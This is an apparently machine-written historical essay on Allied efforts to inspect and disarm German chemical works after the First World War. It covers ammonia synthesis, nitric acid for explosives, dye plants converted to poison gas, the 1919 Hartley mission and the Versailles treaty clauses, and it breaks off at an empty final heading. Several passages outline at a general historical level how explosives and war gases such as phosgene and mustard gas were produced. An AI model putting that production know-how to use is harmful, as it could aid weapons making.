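# Allied inspection of German chemical plants after the Treaty of Versailles

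## One industry for fertiliser, dyes, explosives and poison gas

After the First World War, the Allies set out to disarm Germany, which included inspecting its chemical factories. Allied chemists toured the works along the Rhine in early 1919, after the armistice of 11 November 1918. The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed that June, limited Germany's arms and arms production. The Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control (the Control Commission) supervised German disarmament on land from 1920 to January 1927. Meanwhile, Britain and France tried to get hold of the factories' most valuable process, the synthesis of ammonia from air.

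These factories were hard to disarm because the same firms, sometimes using the same vessels, had made fertiliser, dyes and medicines before 1914 and explosives and poison gas during the war. Germany kept the means to arm again while the factories stayed open, but closing them would have deprived a hungry country of fertiliser.

A country's war potential is what its civilian factories, staff and knowledge could produce for war if redirected. A convertible plant is a civilian plant that can make war products with little or no rebuilding. Chemistry largely determined which German plants were convertible and how quickly, and therefore how much war potential Germany kept after 1918.

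The three most important firms were BASF (Badische Anilin- & Soda-Fabrik) at Ludwigshafen, Bayer at Leverkusen, and Hoechst at Höchst-am-Main. All three had developed as makers of synthetic dyes.

### From air to ammonia

Nitrogen makes up about four-fifths of the air, but most crops and explosives makers can use it only when it is fixed, meaning bound into compounds such as ammonia or nitrates. Before the war, most of the world's fixed nitrogen came by ship from Chile as saltpetre (sodium nitrate) mined in the desert. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) reproduces German figures that put the country's consumption in 1913 at 222,500 tons of nitrogen. Chile supplied 116,000 tons of that, ammonia from gas works 92,000, and BASF's new ammonia process 4,000.

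That process, the Haber-Bosch process, combines nitrogen and hydrogen directly:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

When nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, four volumes of gas become two, so high pressure favours ammonia. The reaction gives out heat, so low temperatures also favour ammonia, but they make the reaction very slow. The chemist Fritz Haber compromised by using about 200 atmospheres, several hundred degrees and a catalyst to speed up the reaction. Even then, he expected the gas to contain only about 8 per cent ammonia at 600°C, so his apparatus removed the ammonia and recirculated the unreacted gas.

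Carl Bosch and his colleagues at BASF turned this bench-top device into a factory. They took nitrogen from air and made hydrogen by blowing steam over red-hot coke, which gives hydrogen and carbon monoxide. More steam then turned the carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and extra hydrogen. Haber's best catalyst had been osmium, and BASF bought around 100 grams of it, probably most of the world's stock. After more than two thousand tests, its chemists found that iron with a small additive could replace it. The reaction vessels were a harder problem, because hot hydrogen under pressure drew carbon out of their steel walls until they burst. Bosch put a soft-iron lining inside a steel shell, with small holes in the shell to let leaking hydrogen escape.

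BASF opened its first ammonia works at Oppau, three kilometres north of Ludwigshafen, on 9 September 1913. The works made twenty tons of ammonia a day at first and soon thirty, and converted the ammonia into ammonium sulphate for farmers.

### From ammonia to explosives

Most military explosives of the period were nitro compounds, which are made with concentrated nitric acid. Ammonia therefore has to be oxidised to nitric acid before it can be used to make them. A plant mixes ammonia with air and passes it over a hot catalyst to produce nitric oxide. The nitric oxide reacts with more oxygen, and water absorbs the product to form dilute nitric acid.

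4NH₃ + 5O₂ → 4NO + 6H₂O

2NO + O₂ → 2NO₂

Explosives require concentrated nitric acid, but distillation alone cannot concentrate dilute acid beyond about 68 per cent. The works needed sulphuric acid to remove the remaining water. A munitions programme therefore needed two pieces of plant, one to make dilute acid by oxidising ammonia and another to concentrate it.

Nitric acid reacts with toluene, a coal-tar product, to make TNT, and with phenol to make picric acid, the main French shell filling. Combined with more ammonia, it makes ammonium nitrate, which is both a fertiliser and an explosive ingredient. German munitions makers were short of toluene, so they stretched their TNT with ammonium nitrate, in a 60:40 mix. A works can also stop at ammonia, combine it with sulphuric acid and sell ammonium sulphate, as Oppau did at first.

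In 1914 manufacturers had little reason to make nitric acid from ammonia. A plant at Gerthe in the Ruhr had done so since 1908, using ammonia from coke ovens, but Chilean saltpetre was cheaper. The Royal Navy gave Germany a reason when its victory off the Falkland Islands on 8 December 1914 ended direct shipments from Chile for the rest of the war.

BASF's chemist Alwin Mittasch found an iron-based oxidation catalyst in July 1914, so the firm did not need the scarce platinum that others used. In October, Bosch promised the army that BASF would supply acid by the following spring. A January 1915 contract gave the firm a state subsidy of six million marks, and it began producing concentrated acid in May. The conversion time (the time a civilian plant needs to reach useful war output) was therefore roughly seven months for a firm that already had a working ammonia plant and a catalyst, and that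 received a state subsidy.

### Output by 1918, and a worked conversion

Oppau made 80 tons of ammonia a day by January 1916 and approached its peak of 250 tons by the beginning of 1917. It was within reach of French aircraft, which first bombed it in May 1915. BASF chose Leuna, near Merseburg in central Germany, for its second works, with brown coal and water close by. Building began on 19 May 1916, and the first tank wagons of ammonia left in late April 1917. By the end of the war Leuna was making about 400 tons a day. Nitric acid output, measured as pure acid, was about 140 tons a day at BASF and 375 at Hoechst.

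A day's ammonia from Oppau shows how these figures fit together. Each molecule of ammonia (molecular weight 17) can give one of nitric acid (63), so in theory 250 tons of ammonia yields

250 × 63 / 17 ≈ 926 tons of nitric acid.

Ammonium nitrate (80) uses two molecules of ammonia, one to make the acid and one to neutralise it. The same 250 tons would give

250 × 80 / (2 × 17) ≈ 588 tons of ammonium nitrate.

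No real works reaches the theoretical output, since some material is lost at every step. But BASF's 140 tons of acid were only about 15 per cent of the theoretical 926, a gap far too large for such losses to explain. That acid accounts for only about 38 tons of ammonia, and BASF had much more ammonia than it could oxidise. Some of the rest went to Hoechst, which relied partly on ammonia from Oppau, and some was used to neutralise acid in making ammonium nitrate.

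The army's own estimate points the same way. In the autumn of 1914 it put its needs at 12,000 tons of explosives a month or more. Suppose all of that were TNT. Each molecule (227) takes three of nitric acid, so the month's supply needs, in theory, about 10,000 tons of acid, or 333 tons a day. The ammonia behind that much acid is only about 90 tons a day, little more than a third of Oppau's output in 1918. BASF's acid plant would have covered about two-fifths of it. (The army's appetite had grown a good deal by then: in September 1916 it wanted 14,000 tons of propellant powder a month, quite apart from what went into the shells. The 1914 figure gives a sense of size and no more.)

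Ammonia oxidation, not ammonia synthesis, was therefore the step closest to war use. Without an acid plant, an ammonia works could supply fertiliser but not explosives, so an inspector worried about explosives would have done well to start with the oxidation converters and concentrating towers, which were not hard to find. Hoechst had 252 converters by the end of the war, each with a platinum gauze twenty inches across.

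Even this is a matter of degree, because nitric acid also had peaceful uses. Dye makers used it routinely, and a Norwegian firm had been making calcium nitrate fertiliser from it since before the war. The German wartime plant stood out for its size and cost. Hoechst's process was uneconomic, and the firm shut much of it down once the fighting stopped.

### Did the Haber-Bosch process make the war possible?

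Many people on the Allied side thought synthetic ammonia had enabled Germany to wage war. The American chemist Norris, who had just toured the factories, wrote in *The Manufacture of War Gases in Germany* (1919) that the money spent on the ammonia plant "made it possible for Germany to go to war." Lord Moulton, who had run Britain's explosives supply, claimed that Germany had delayed war until its "Haber factories" were ready. The British industrialist Herbert Levinstein thought Germany would have collapsed after the Battle of the Marne without the Oppau plant.

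The dates do not support them. At the time of the Battle of the Marne, in September 1914, the Oppau plant was a year old and making fertiliser. BASF's acid plant did not open until eight months later.

Travis (2015), in *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I*, calls the story a myth and cites as evidence a letter from Field Marshal Hindenburg's office dated 20 September 1916. According to the letter, Germany was producing 8,000 tons of ammonia a month from coke ovens, 5,000 from Oppau and 4,700 from cyanamide works, which puts Oppau's share at 28 per cent. Cyanamide was the rival method of fixing nitrogen. It heats calcium carbide in nitrogen, then uses steam to release ammonia from the product. The process uses a lot of electricity, but German firms understood it well in 1914, and the state paid for two large new works in 1915.

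According to Travis, the Haber-Bosch process became prominent only in 1917, when Leuna opened. Leuna's first train left on 28 April 1917, eighteen months before the armistice, so the process was decisive for roughly the last third of the war.

That finding is a sound answer to the claims about 1914 and 1915, but the 28 per cent probably understates Oppau's military importance, because most coke-oven ammonia went to farms. Excluding it, Oppau supplied about half of the remaining ammonia in September 1916. Brigadier-General Harold Hartley, the Oxford chemist who headed the British mission to the factories, made a more careful claim than Moulton or Levinstein. He thought Germany probably could not have fought on after 1916 without the process, and Hindenburg's figures do not rule this out.

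Germany had three sources of ammonia, and any of them could feed an acid plant. This mattered for disarmament because controlling one process would not have given control of German explosives production.

### From dyes to war gases

Coal tar was the second link between peacetime and wartime production. Gas works and coke ovens produce tar as a by-product, which yields benzene, toluene and phenol. Dye makers treat these with nitric acid, sulphuric acid or chlorine to make intermediates, and the same intermediate may be processed into a dye, a drug, an explosive or a war gas. At Bayer's works in Leverkusen, Norris found the buildings arranged in this order of production, with stores along the river, then the heavy inorganic chemicals, then plants for nitration, sulphonation and chlorination, and finally the dye and drug houses.

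The German army turned to this industry for gas almost as soon as the war began. In October 1914 it fired about 3,000 shells at British and Indian troops near Neuve Chapelle. The shells contained an irritant made from a dye intermediate and had hardly any effect. The first large gas attack to succeed came on 22 April 1915, when the army released chlorine near Ypres. The dye factories had supplied the chlorine in steel cylinders.

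Phosgene is the clearest example of the overlap. It is a simple compound of carbon monoxide and chlorine that attacks the lungs with delayed effects, and it is also an ordinary reagent in dye making. Bayer made it before the war, and when Norris visited in February 1919 the firm was making it for dyes again, in a plant he described as "intact ready for use." The carbon monoxide came from a by-product of the works' own vats. To turn such a plant to war, a government need only send the phosgene to the military. Because this takes almost no time, an inspector who finds the plant running learns very little about anyone's intentions.

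Bayer already had part of the plant needed for diphosgene, a liquid relative of phosgene, but installed the chlorination and distillation equipment specially. For mustard gas, BASF made an intermediate and Bayer carried out the last step in standard vessels of a type the works used for many other operations. One of the arsenic compounds needed no specially designed apparatus, because several of the steps in making it were also routine in making azo dyes.

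Some of the strongest advocates of the connection between dyes and gas had a domestic interest in it. In the British Parliament, an MP asked the War Secretary to publish the introduction to Hartley's report so that the public could learn how far the German dye industry had kept the German armies in the field (Hansard, 1920). His stated reason was the public interest in building up a British dye industry. Norris, who had seen the plant, also supports the connection, even though he thought American chemists had little to fear from their German rivals.

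### Which works the Allies held

Under the armistice, Allied armies occupied the Rhineland, which contained most of Germany's famous chemical firms. Bayer's Leverkusen works was in the British zone. BASF's works at Ludwigshafen and Oppau were in the French zone, as were Hoechst and the smaller firm of Kalle at Biebrich. The American zone had no important chemical works.

| Works | Product | Tons a day in 1918 | Position after the armistice |
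|---|---|---|---|
| Oppau (BASF) | Ammonia | 250 | Occupied zone, French |
| Leuna (BASF) | Ammonia | 400 | Outside the occupied zone |
| Ludwigshafen and Oppau (BASF) | Nitric acid | 140 | Occupied zone, French |
| Hoechst | Nitric acid | 375 | Occupied zone, French |

More than 60 per cent of Germany's synthetic ammonia therefore came from Leuna, which Allied troops did not guard, although they did guard the acid plants at BASF and Hoechst. Leuna had sent its first trainload of ammonia to Ludwigshafen in 1917 for conversion into nitric acid and ammonium nitrate, and the French controlled Ludwigshafen by the end of 1918.

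## The Allied chemists' tour of the Rhineland factories, February 1919

An inter-Allied party of chemists under Hartley made the first inspection of the Rhineland factories in February 1919, to find out what the factories had made for the war and how. The Allies had no disarmament treaty to enforce yet, but their armies were on the Rhine. Apart from the short time allowed, conditions for the inspection were nearly ideal.

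### Orders and leverage

The Allied chemical warfare services proposed the mission to their governments soon after the armistice, but almost three months passed before it reached the factories. *The Riddle of the Rhine* (Lefebure, 1923) criticizes the Allies for this delay. Lefebure, a former British gas officer, had surveyed the Rhine factories himself after the armistice and acknowledged in his preface that he had since formed ties with the dye industry.

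The governments confined the inquiry to war products and ordered the Germans to supply complete details of war gases, anti-gas material, explosives and propellants. Norris, one of two officers from the American Chemical Warfare Service, counted twenty-five or more chemists in the party, from Britain, France, Belgium, Italy and the United States. The American Ordnance Department sent four officers to look into explosives and propellants, and a chemist from the Chemical Warfare Service joined them at the ammonia plant. The Americans left Paris by car on 30 January, spent about ten days in Cologne visiting works in the British zone, and moved on to the French zone in mid-February.

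The firms complied because they had little choice. British or French officers already supervised all the large works, and the armies could close any of them. At Leverkusen the British also controlled the raw materials entering the zone and the goods leaving it. Bayer was running at a small fraction of its normal output, with much of its staff on repairs, and a refusal would have put even this remaining production at risk.

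The managers also benefited from the occupation. Several told the visitors that it was the best thing that could have happened, because men across the Rhine were refusing to work and demanding unheard-of pay. One director reportedly fled his employees by river at night and returned when the British army arrived. The armies could shut a works, but they also protected its managers from the workers, and it is hard to say which did more to secure the managers' cooperation.

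### How the visitors questioned a factory

At Leverkusen the director first handed over a plan of the works and explained what went on in each building. The whole party saw the more interesting buildings. A committee later went through every building to check what the director had said and to look for war production he had not mentioned.

Specialist groups then examined individual products. For gases, the director supplied a list of what the works had made. The committee called in the chemist who had run each process to describe the method, apparatus, raw materials and output. Any member could ask questions, and stenographers recorded the answers. With the chemist's account on record, everyone walked to the plant, where he explained the process again while the visitors noted the equipment and sketched its main parts.

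Output was harder to establish because most of the firms had removed their books before the Allied troops arrived. The chemists used the size of the apparatus and their knowledge of the process to estimate what each plant could normally produce, then compared this with the firm's own figure. Norris thought the firms' figures reasonable.

His own data on diphosgene at Bayer show how much such a check can prove. The works had 33 reaction vessels. Each took a charge of 1,500 to 2,000 litres, which in theory would yield about 4.8 to 6.4 tons of diphosgene, and each charge took 8 to 14 days. The smallest charge and the slowest reaction give, over a 30-day month,

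33 × (30 / 14) × 4.8 ≈ 340 tons,

and the largest charge and the fastest reaction give

33 × (30 / 8) × 6.4 ≈ 790 tons.

Bayer's figure was 300 tons a month. Allowing for losses and for time spent filling, emptying and repairing the vessels, that is believable, but so is 400 and perhaps 500. Checking the figure against the vessels' capacity would have exposed a firm that greatly overstated its output, but it was much less likely to expose one that understated it, as firms in a defeated country would be tempted to do.

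False statements about chemistry were easier to catch. One chemist gave a false account of how his works prepared the catalyst used to make ethylene for the mustard gas process. American laboratories had studied that catalyst in detail, so the visitors could tell him where he was wrong and why. He confessed when they inspected the plant, and tried to make up for the false account by explaining his experiments at length.

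Norris reported that such attempts "happened but seldom," but he could count only the ones the visitors noticed. They noticed this one because they already knew the answer. Norris had seen nearly all the gases made in the laboratory, which helped him recognise invented accounts. He was least able to do so at Oppau, where the ammonia and ammonia oxidation plants were the only things on the tour that he found strikingly new.

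In one step towards making mustard gas, a BASF workman had to balance the flow of two gases into a tank. The firm gave no fuller details, saying that the balance was a matter of the man's judgment. This may well have been true, since every chemical works depends on some tacit knowledge, meaning working skill that drawings and descriptions do not convey. But the reply was also convenient, and the Allied chemists could not tell in an afternoon's visit whether the firm was being evasive.

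### The promise about commercial secrets

At the start of the questioning, the visitors assured the Germans that they wanted facts about war products and would not pry into secrets of commercial value in peacetime. The visitors had to enter every building, but the Germans could decline to answer detailed questions if the answers would reveal a commercial secret. Norris credited this assurance with creating "a more or less cordial relation," and he thought the descriptions he received were mostly correct.

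Military and commercial secrets overlapped. BASF used ethyl chloride to make an arsenic compound that Hoechst turned into a war gas. Because ethyl chloride also had important peacetime uses, BASF did not describe how it was making the chemical. Bayer gave only a general outline of its wartime process for synthetic rubber, which it hoped to go on using after the war.

These gaps were small for an inquiry into what the factories had made since 1914, but more serious for anyone judging war potential, because a works' ability to make gas in future lay largely in its ordinary intermediates and general-purpose vessels. Lefebure describes an official mission that asked to see the plant for a photographic chemical. The guides led its members to a large building full of assorted equipment and explained that the firm avoided single-product plant on principle. He concluded that an inspection able to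 detect hidden gas production would have "to probe deeply into the technical and commercial secrets of the factories," which Hartley's party had promised not to do.

Despite the promise, cooperation at Oppau was limited. The head of the works proudly showed Norris the research laboratory. Lieutenant McConnel of the US Navy, whose account Lefebure quotes, wanted to see more. He found the staff polite but sullen, and willing to tolerate only a cursory look. On his third day they told him they would complain formally to the Peace Conference if he continued. Lefebure blamed the Allies for accepting too easily that Oppau was mainly a fertiliser works.

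The two Americans probably had different experiences because they asked about different things. Most of the gas processes were already in the chemical literature, so a firm lost little by describing them. The ammonia process was worth a lot of money, as the British found when they later studied it at Oppau.

### What the tour missed

The Americans had half a day at Kalle, about three-quarters of a day at Hoechst, and less than two days for Ludwigshafen and Oppau together, where BASF employed about 15,000 workmen. Norris said they would have learned more with more time. He thought the British and French were better placed because both had stationed chemists inside the plants in their zones to watch daily operations.

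Some of the evidence was gone before the party arrived. At Leverkusen the visitors saw the room where Bayer had packed gas masks, by its own account 40,000 a day, but the filling machines and test apparatus had been removed.

Wartime secrecy was another obstacle. According to Norris, Berlin directed production and told each plant where to send its product, and nobody at the plants knew where materials came from or where they ended up. He believed BASF and Bayer did not know they were working together on mustard gas.

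That is hard to reconcile with the report of Hartley's mission. According to a passage that Lefebure quotes from it, when the government wanted a new gas, it called the firms to a conference in Berlin "to determine how manufacture should be subdivided." The directors who attended must have had some idea of what each firm was doing. Perhaps the secrecy applied only to the chemists below them. Or perhaps Norris's informants knew more than they told him, which he could not have checked by inspecting vessels.

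The tour was also limited to the occupied zone, so the chemists could not visit Leuna. Norris could get no information about gas made outside the zone, though Lefebure lists the Berlin dye firm AGFA as carrying out the last step in making one of the arsenic gases.

### How much gas the works had made

Norris published production figures for the works he visited. The largest are these.

| Works | Gas | Period of production | Average tons a month | Total tons |
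|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer | Mustard gas | July 1917 to November 1918 | 300 | 4,800 |
| Bayer | Diphosgene | June 1915 to October 1918 | 300 | 12,000 |
| Bayer | Chlorpicrin | Summer 1916 to November 1918 | 200 | 6,000 |
| Hoechst | Diphosgene | September 1916 to November 1918 | 139 | 3,616 |
| BASF | Phosgene | From before the war | 288 | 10,682 |

(Chlorpicrin is a lung irritant that the German army mixed with diphosgene in its shells.)

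The figures vary in quality. Bayer's totals are the monthly rate multiplied by the number of months (300 × 16 = 4,800 for mustard gas and 300 × 40 = 12,000 for diphosgene), so they add nothing to the monthly rate, which the visitors could check only against the apparatus. The totals for Hoechst and BASF are exact enough to suggest that somebody still had records. Adding the rows together would count some phosgene twice, because BASF sent it to Hoechst as a raw material for diphosgene.

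Average output also understates what the plant could produce. BASF made 621 tons of phosgene in its best month, more than double its average. Lefebure gives similar figures for several of these gases, including a capacity of 600 tons of phosgene a month at BASF. He probably drew on the same inquiry, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

Lefebure put average gas production across the I.G., the cartel to which all these firms belonged, at at least 3,000 tons a month. Norris's monthly averages for every gas at the works he saw add up to roughly 1,700 tons. Works outside the occupied zone might account for some of the difference, but Lefebure does not show how he reached his figure.

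### Nothing to fear, or arsenals in disguise

Norris came home convinced "that we had nothing to fear from German chemical industry." He was writing about trade, and went on to say that American firms could compete successfully if they had protection from unfair methods. He was also unimpressed on military grounds. The Germans had invented no new war gases, but had chosen skilfully among known compounds and made them mostly by published methods. He expected only phosgene and mustard gas to matter in another war, and thought the American processes for both far superior. He concluded that what the party had learned about gas had no real military value.

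One of his own stories should have made him less confident in the Allied lead in chemistry. Carl Duisberg, Bayer's director, told him that German chemists had examined an unexploded Allied mustard gas shell, found a by-product in it, and used this to work out the quicker production method the Allies were using. By the armistice, the Germans had almost finished a large plant to use that method.

Hartley's mission emphasised production in its report. Winston Churchill, then War Secretary, confirmed to Parliament in November 1920 that the mission had clearly established a close connection between making toxic substances and making synthetic dyes (Hansard, 1920). According to *Poison Gas Factories* (1921), a cable in the New Zealand newspaper Press, the British mission found that the dye factories had military value because many of the substances needed for a new gas were difficult to prepare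 and only those factories could produce them quickly. The cable said the mission also reported that Germany's chemical industry now had a greater productive capacity than before the war.

The phrase "arsenals in disguise" is Lefebure's own, and his book gives the industrial evidence for it. Two of the steps in making mustard gas used processes that BASF had developed for indigo dye. By the armistice, BASF had expanded from twelve large prewar units to seventy-two for one step, and from three to eighteen for the other. The new units were identical to the old ones, so the firm did not need to design or test them. Hoechst made chlorpicrin in its synthetic indigo plant without installing anything new. Leverkusen converted dye plant to TNT production in six weeks and made 250 tons a month. Britain, which had no industry of this kind, began work on mustard gas in July 1917 and took more than a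 year to produce it successfully on a large scale.

The word "disguise" fits some of these cases better than others. A works that must build sixty more units before it can supply an army is not yet an arsenal, and an inspector could count the units as they were built. Hoechst's indigo plant is more worrying because there was no building work to notice. Conversion times varied by gas, even within a single firm, and a general verdict on "the dye industry" obscures these differences.

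Norris and the mission's report disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The cable, too, says that technical practice in German factories was not markedly superior to England's. Norris found Leverkusen in perfect condition, ready to run at full efficiency once trade resumed, and attributed German success to organisation and research. On both accounts, the Germans knew little that the Allies did not, but had much more plant and experience in using it. Such a country has few gas secrets worth extracting but considerable war potential, and learning how Bayer made mustard gas did not reduce the company's ability to make more.

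Norris also recommended protecting his country's industry from German trading methods, and the cable reported that British makers of organic chemicals needed considerable assistance before they could withstand German competition. Some readers soon used the report to argue for limits on German industry.

### The manufacturers' mission

The British government was meanwhile preparing to investigate the matters that Hartley's party had promised to leave alone. According to Hansard, Sir Arthur Steel-Maitland of the Department of Overseas Trade told the House of Commons on 30 April 1919 that the chemical mission had returned and reported on poison gas, but had yet to report on other subjects. His department was arranging for a second party, of chemical manufacturers, to study the German industry "from a commercial point of view."

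Steel-Maitland was answering Sir Kingsley Wood, who complained that French and American manufacturers had already been inside the factories and that the delay was handicapping British firms. Wood also asked how the government had chosen the representatives of British chemical manufacturers who had inspected munition factories in the occupied area about three months earlier, but Steel-Maitland did not say. If Wood had his facts right, commercial rivals were touring the works at about the time Hartley's party was giving its assurance. Either way, a German director who had opened his buildings in February because of that assurance had reason to trust the next one less.

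A disagreement over the size of the party delayed the tour. The military authorities found it difficult to handle more than six or eight visitors at a time, while the Chemical Manufacturers' Association insisted that a party of fewer than twenty could not represent its industries. The Governor of Cologne had now agreed to take up to twenty, on seven days' notice.

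## What the Treaty of Versailles banned and what it left alone

The peace conference in Paris was finishing the treaty while British manufacturers waited to tour the Rhineland. Germany signed it on 28 June 1919, and it came into force on 10 January 1920. It gave the Allies much wider rights of inspection than Hartley's chemists had had. The treaty restricted arms and their manufacture but left the chemical industry as such alone, and its drafters did not settle the boundary between the two.

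### The articles on war material

Five articles in Part V of the treaty concerned chemistry. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919) gives their wording in English. Prosecutors used this copy after the Second World War.

| Article | What Germany had to do | Deadline after the treaty came into force |
|---|---|---|
| 168 | Make war material only in factories the Allies approved, and close all others | Three months for the closures |
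| 169 | Surrender surplus arms and war material, and "special plant" for making military material | Two months |
| 170 | Stop importing and exporting war material | None |
| 171 | Stop making and importing poison gas, and materials "specially intended" for making, storing or using it | None |
| 172 | Disclose how it had made its wartime explosives and toxic substances | Three months |

None of these articles defines "war material". The term usually follows "arms" and "munitions", sometimes with "any" before it or "of every kind" after it, which suggests that the drafters wanted it to be broad. Its narrowest meaning was finished weapons and military equipment, but it could also include anything an army had used up in the war, even the nitric acid that went into its explosives.

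The drafters were more cautious in restricting equipment than in restricting products. Article 169 covered only "special plant intended for the manufacture of military material", and Article 171 has a similar phrase. A standard vessel is not special plant, and both Bayer and BASF had used standard dye-making equipment to make mustard gas. The wording was therefore harder to apply to plants that could switch easily between dyes and gas.

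The word "intended" was no clearer, because the articles do not specify whose intention counted, or at what date. A firm might have built a plant for war and since converted it to make fertiliser, or built it to make dyes and then used it to make gas.

The Covenant of the League of Nations, which opens the same treaty, obliged League members to exchange information on the condition of their industries "adaptable to war-like purposes", according to the text in Coordinamento Adriatico's *Trattato di Versailles* (1919). That phrase comes close to describing war potential, but it does not appear in the disarmament articles, which bound Germany from the start. Under the Covenant, members had only to share information, and Germany did not join the League until 1926.

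### What Germany had to disclose

Article 172 required the German government to reveal "the nature and mode of manufacture" of the explosives, toxic substances and similar preparations that it had used in the war or prepared for use. The duty covered only these wartime substances, so Germany did not have to report a gas that its chemists discovered in 1921.

In February, Hartley's party had promised not to pry into secrets of commercial value. Article 172 made no exception for such secrets, and Germany could hardly have answered honestly without revealing some. A full description of how BASF made its share of the mustard gas would also have described part of its indigo process. The article also did not stop the Allied governments from passing the answers to their own manufacturers.

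The treaty also did not specify how detailed a description of a "mode of manufacture" had to be. A page of chemical equations could qualify, and so could a complete set of drawings with temperatures, pressures and catalyst recipes. Only the drawings would help a rival build the plant, and even they would leave out the workmen's tacit knowledge.

### Powers of inspection

Articles 203 to 208 set out the powers of the Control Commission. Its members could go anywhere in Germany as often as they thought desirable, so they could now visit Leuna. The German government had to tell them where its arms works were and what the works did, and hand over any documents the Commission considered necessary to carry out the military clauses. It also had to provide labour for demolition and pay the Commission's costs. A note in the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* gives the military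 commission's costs as 21,834,287 gold marks.

The treaty did not clearly allow the Commission to check whether a dye works had started making gas again. Under Article 203 the commissions supervised those clauses "for the execution of which a time-limit is prescribed", and the ban on making gas had no time limit. Read strictly, this let the Commission oversee the surrender of gas-making plant under Article 169, but not later compliance with the ban. Article 208 supported a broader reading, because it made the Commission the Allies' representative in all matters concerning the military clauses. An inspector could therefore cite it if a German official used Article 203 to refuse him entry.

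The time limit came out of a long quarrel. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968) reconstructs it from the conference minutes and the delegates' memoirs. The French wanted permanent control. The American general Tasker Bliss objected that the Senate would probably reject any treaty that kept American troops abroad indefinitely. The Americans also argued that permanent control was incompatible with German sovereignty, while the British feared that it would breed the resentment the peace was supposed to end. On 17 March 1919 the British and Americans prevailed. The drafters expected the commissions to finish by 31 March 1920, but the military commission stayed until January 1927.

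On 2 April the French proposed that, after the inspectors left, the League's Council should have to investigate at once whenever a signatory complained of a violation. President Wilson thought this unnecessary, because any member could already bring a complaint. The final text, Article 213, obliged Germany to assist any investigation that the Council, by majority vote, considered necessary. So once the Commission had gone, inspectors could enter a German dye works under the treaty only after such a vote.

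### The option on dyestuffs

Part VIII of the treaty, on reparations, made the same industry a source of payment. Its Annex VI gave the Reparation Commission, the Allied body that assessed and collected what Germany owed, an option on German dyes and drugs. The Commission could claim up to half of the stock of each kind that Germany held when the treaty came into force. Until 1 January 1925 it could also claim up to a quarter of what Germany had produced of each kind in the previous six months. The Commission fixed the prices, and the deliveries counted towards reparations.

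If production had fallen below normal, the Commission could take a quarter of the normal amount instead. Suppose German firms normally made 1,000 tons of a dye in six months but had made only 400. The Commission could still claim 250 tons, more than 60 per cent of actual output. This rule protected the Allies against a deliberate slowdown. It also gave them a reason to keep the dye works busy, which was hard to reconcile with any plan to shrink the works for disarmament.

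The annex covered intermediates used in dyeing if firms made them for sale. This is the treaty's only direct mention of intermediates, and it appears in the part on reparations. To exercise its option, the Reparation Commission could ask for details of stocks and output. Those figures would have been useful to anyone watching for war production, since an intermediate made in quantity but not turned into dye would have needed an explanation. But the figures went to the Commission, which was concerned with payment, and the definition excluded intermediates that a firm made and used up in its own works.

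### How the drafters reached these terms

The Allied leaders took up German disarmament largely because they wanted to bring their own soldiers home. Marshal Foch, the Allied commander-in-chief, wanted Britain to keep 1,700,000 men under arms. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, doubted that the country would accept this, and on 23 January 1919 he proposed drastic cuts in Germany's forces instead.

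Foch replied the next day that inspectors would see only what the Germans wished them to see. He said the Allies might take over some munitions factories but could not occupy them all. Field Marshal Haig wanted a guarantee that the factories would be destroyed. The Italian general Armando Diaz proposed to destroy or control every source of arms, including mines. Lloyd George thought the Allies could make disarmament effective by controlling Germany's food and raw materials and seizing its weapons.

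The leaders handed the problem to a committee under Louis Loucheur, who had been France's armaments minister during the war. In its report of 7 February, the committee recommended a smaller German army, fixed numbers of weapons, control of the factories that produced them, and a system to supervise these measures. The committee intended the scheme only for the armistice, a matter of months. Burns and Urquidi nevertheless treat it as the model for every later discussion of German disarmament.

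By their account, Wilson objected to the way the Allies would impose the plan. He did not want to keep adding conditions to the armistice if the only way to enforce them was to restart the war. He suggested that Germany cut its forces and give up "a proper proportion of her mischievous equipment" in exchange for the Allies relaxing the blockade and reducing their occupying army. Lloyd George supported him. Georges Clemenceau, the French premier, refused to negotiate with the Germans at all, and the idea went no further.

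The Supreme War Council's *Minutes of the 3rd Meeting of the 13th Session* (1919), which cover 10 February, show the same anxiety. Arthur Balfour, the British foreign secretary, complained that Germany had not yet handed over all the submarines and merchant ships it had promised. A British admiral said the navy had no suitable penalties to apply. Wilson warned that using force would end the armistice, and preferred economic pressure, which the Allies could increase gradually. Loucheur attended, but the minutes record no discussion of his factory scheme.

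The Council appointed a committee to advise on enforcement. Two days later, the committee recommended that the Allies add nothing to the armistice and instead write the final military terms at once and impose them. The drafting went to a new committee under Foch, made up entirely of military advisers. Article 168, with its list of approved factories, probably grew out of Loucheur's proposal to control production. The article was narrower than Diaz had wanted, since it applied to arms works but not to the mines and materials that supplied them.

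The leaders argued longest about conscription and the size of the German army. They came closest to the problem of civilian factories that could be converted to war production when they discussed aircraft. Everyone agreed that Germany could easily adapt commercial aeroplanes for war, and the French, British, Italian and Japanese delegates wanted to go on controlling all German aviation after the peace. The American secretary of state, Robert Lansing, compared aircraft to horses, which could pull a gun or a plough, and preferred to take away the guns rather than the aircraft. On 17 March Wilson asked whether the Allies should also limit the manufacture of trains, since trains could carry guns. He refused to go any further, and the others dropped their proposal.

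Burns and Urquidi do not report anyone applying this argument to chemicals, but the treaty's articles on chemistry take the same approach, banning the weapon and leaving in place the industry that could be converted to make it. The argument is weaker for chemicals because a phosgene plant has no military fittings to remove. An aeroplane without guns or bomb racks is at least a poorer weapon, and an inspector can see that they are missing.

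Burns and Urquidi do not report a dispute over whether Article 172 would force German firms to give up commercial secrets, although its wording gave grounds for one. They say the leaders returned to Part V in mid-April and made some late changes, mostly minor and technical, but their history does not list them all. An argument about chemical secrets could have taken place then and been left out.

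Some readers at the time saw the military terms mainly as a blow to gun makers. The Spectator (1919) mentioned the ban on poison gas in its 10 May summary, but the only firm it named was Krupp, whose exports of guns and shells the treaty would end.

### Four plants under the treaty

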